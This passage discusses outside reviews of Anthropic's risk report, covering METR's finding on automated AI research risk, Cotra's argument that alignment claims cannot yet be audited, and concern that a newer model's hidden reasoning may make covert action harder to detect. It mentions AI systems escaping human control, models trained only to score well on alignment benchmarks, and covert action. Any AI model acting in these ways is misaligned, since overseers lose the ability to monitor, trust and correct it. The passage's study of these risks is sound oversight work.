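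METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews support Anthropic's overall risk rating more than its reasoning for that rating.

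Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can properly audit such claims yet. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Companies also don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. On this view, publishing the evidence matters more for now than an auditor's approval, because other researchers can then work out which measurements predict anything.

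Both of METR's reviews cover models from July 2026. Anthropic has since introduced Mythos 5.2, which Lindsey describes as much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That ability could make covert action harder to detect, so Anthropic needs new evidence for the claim that most of its argument depends on.
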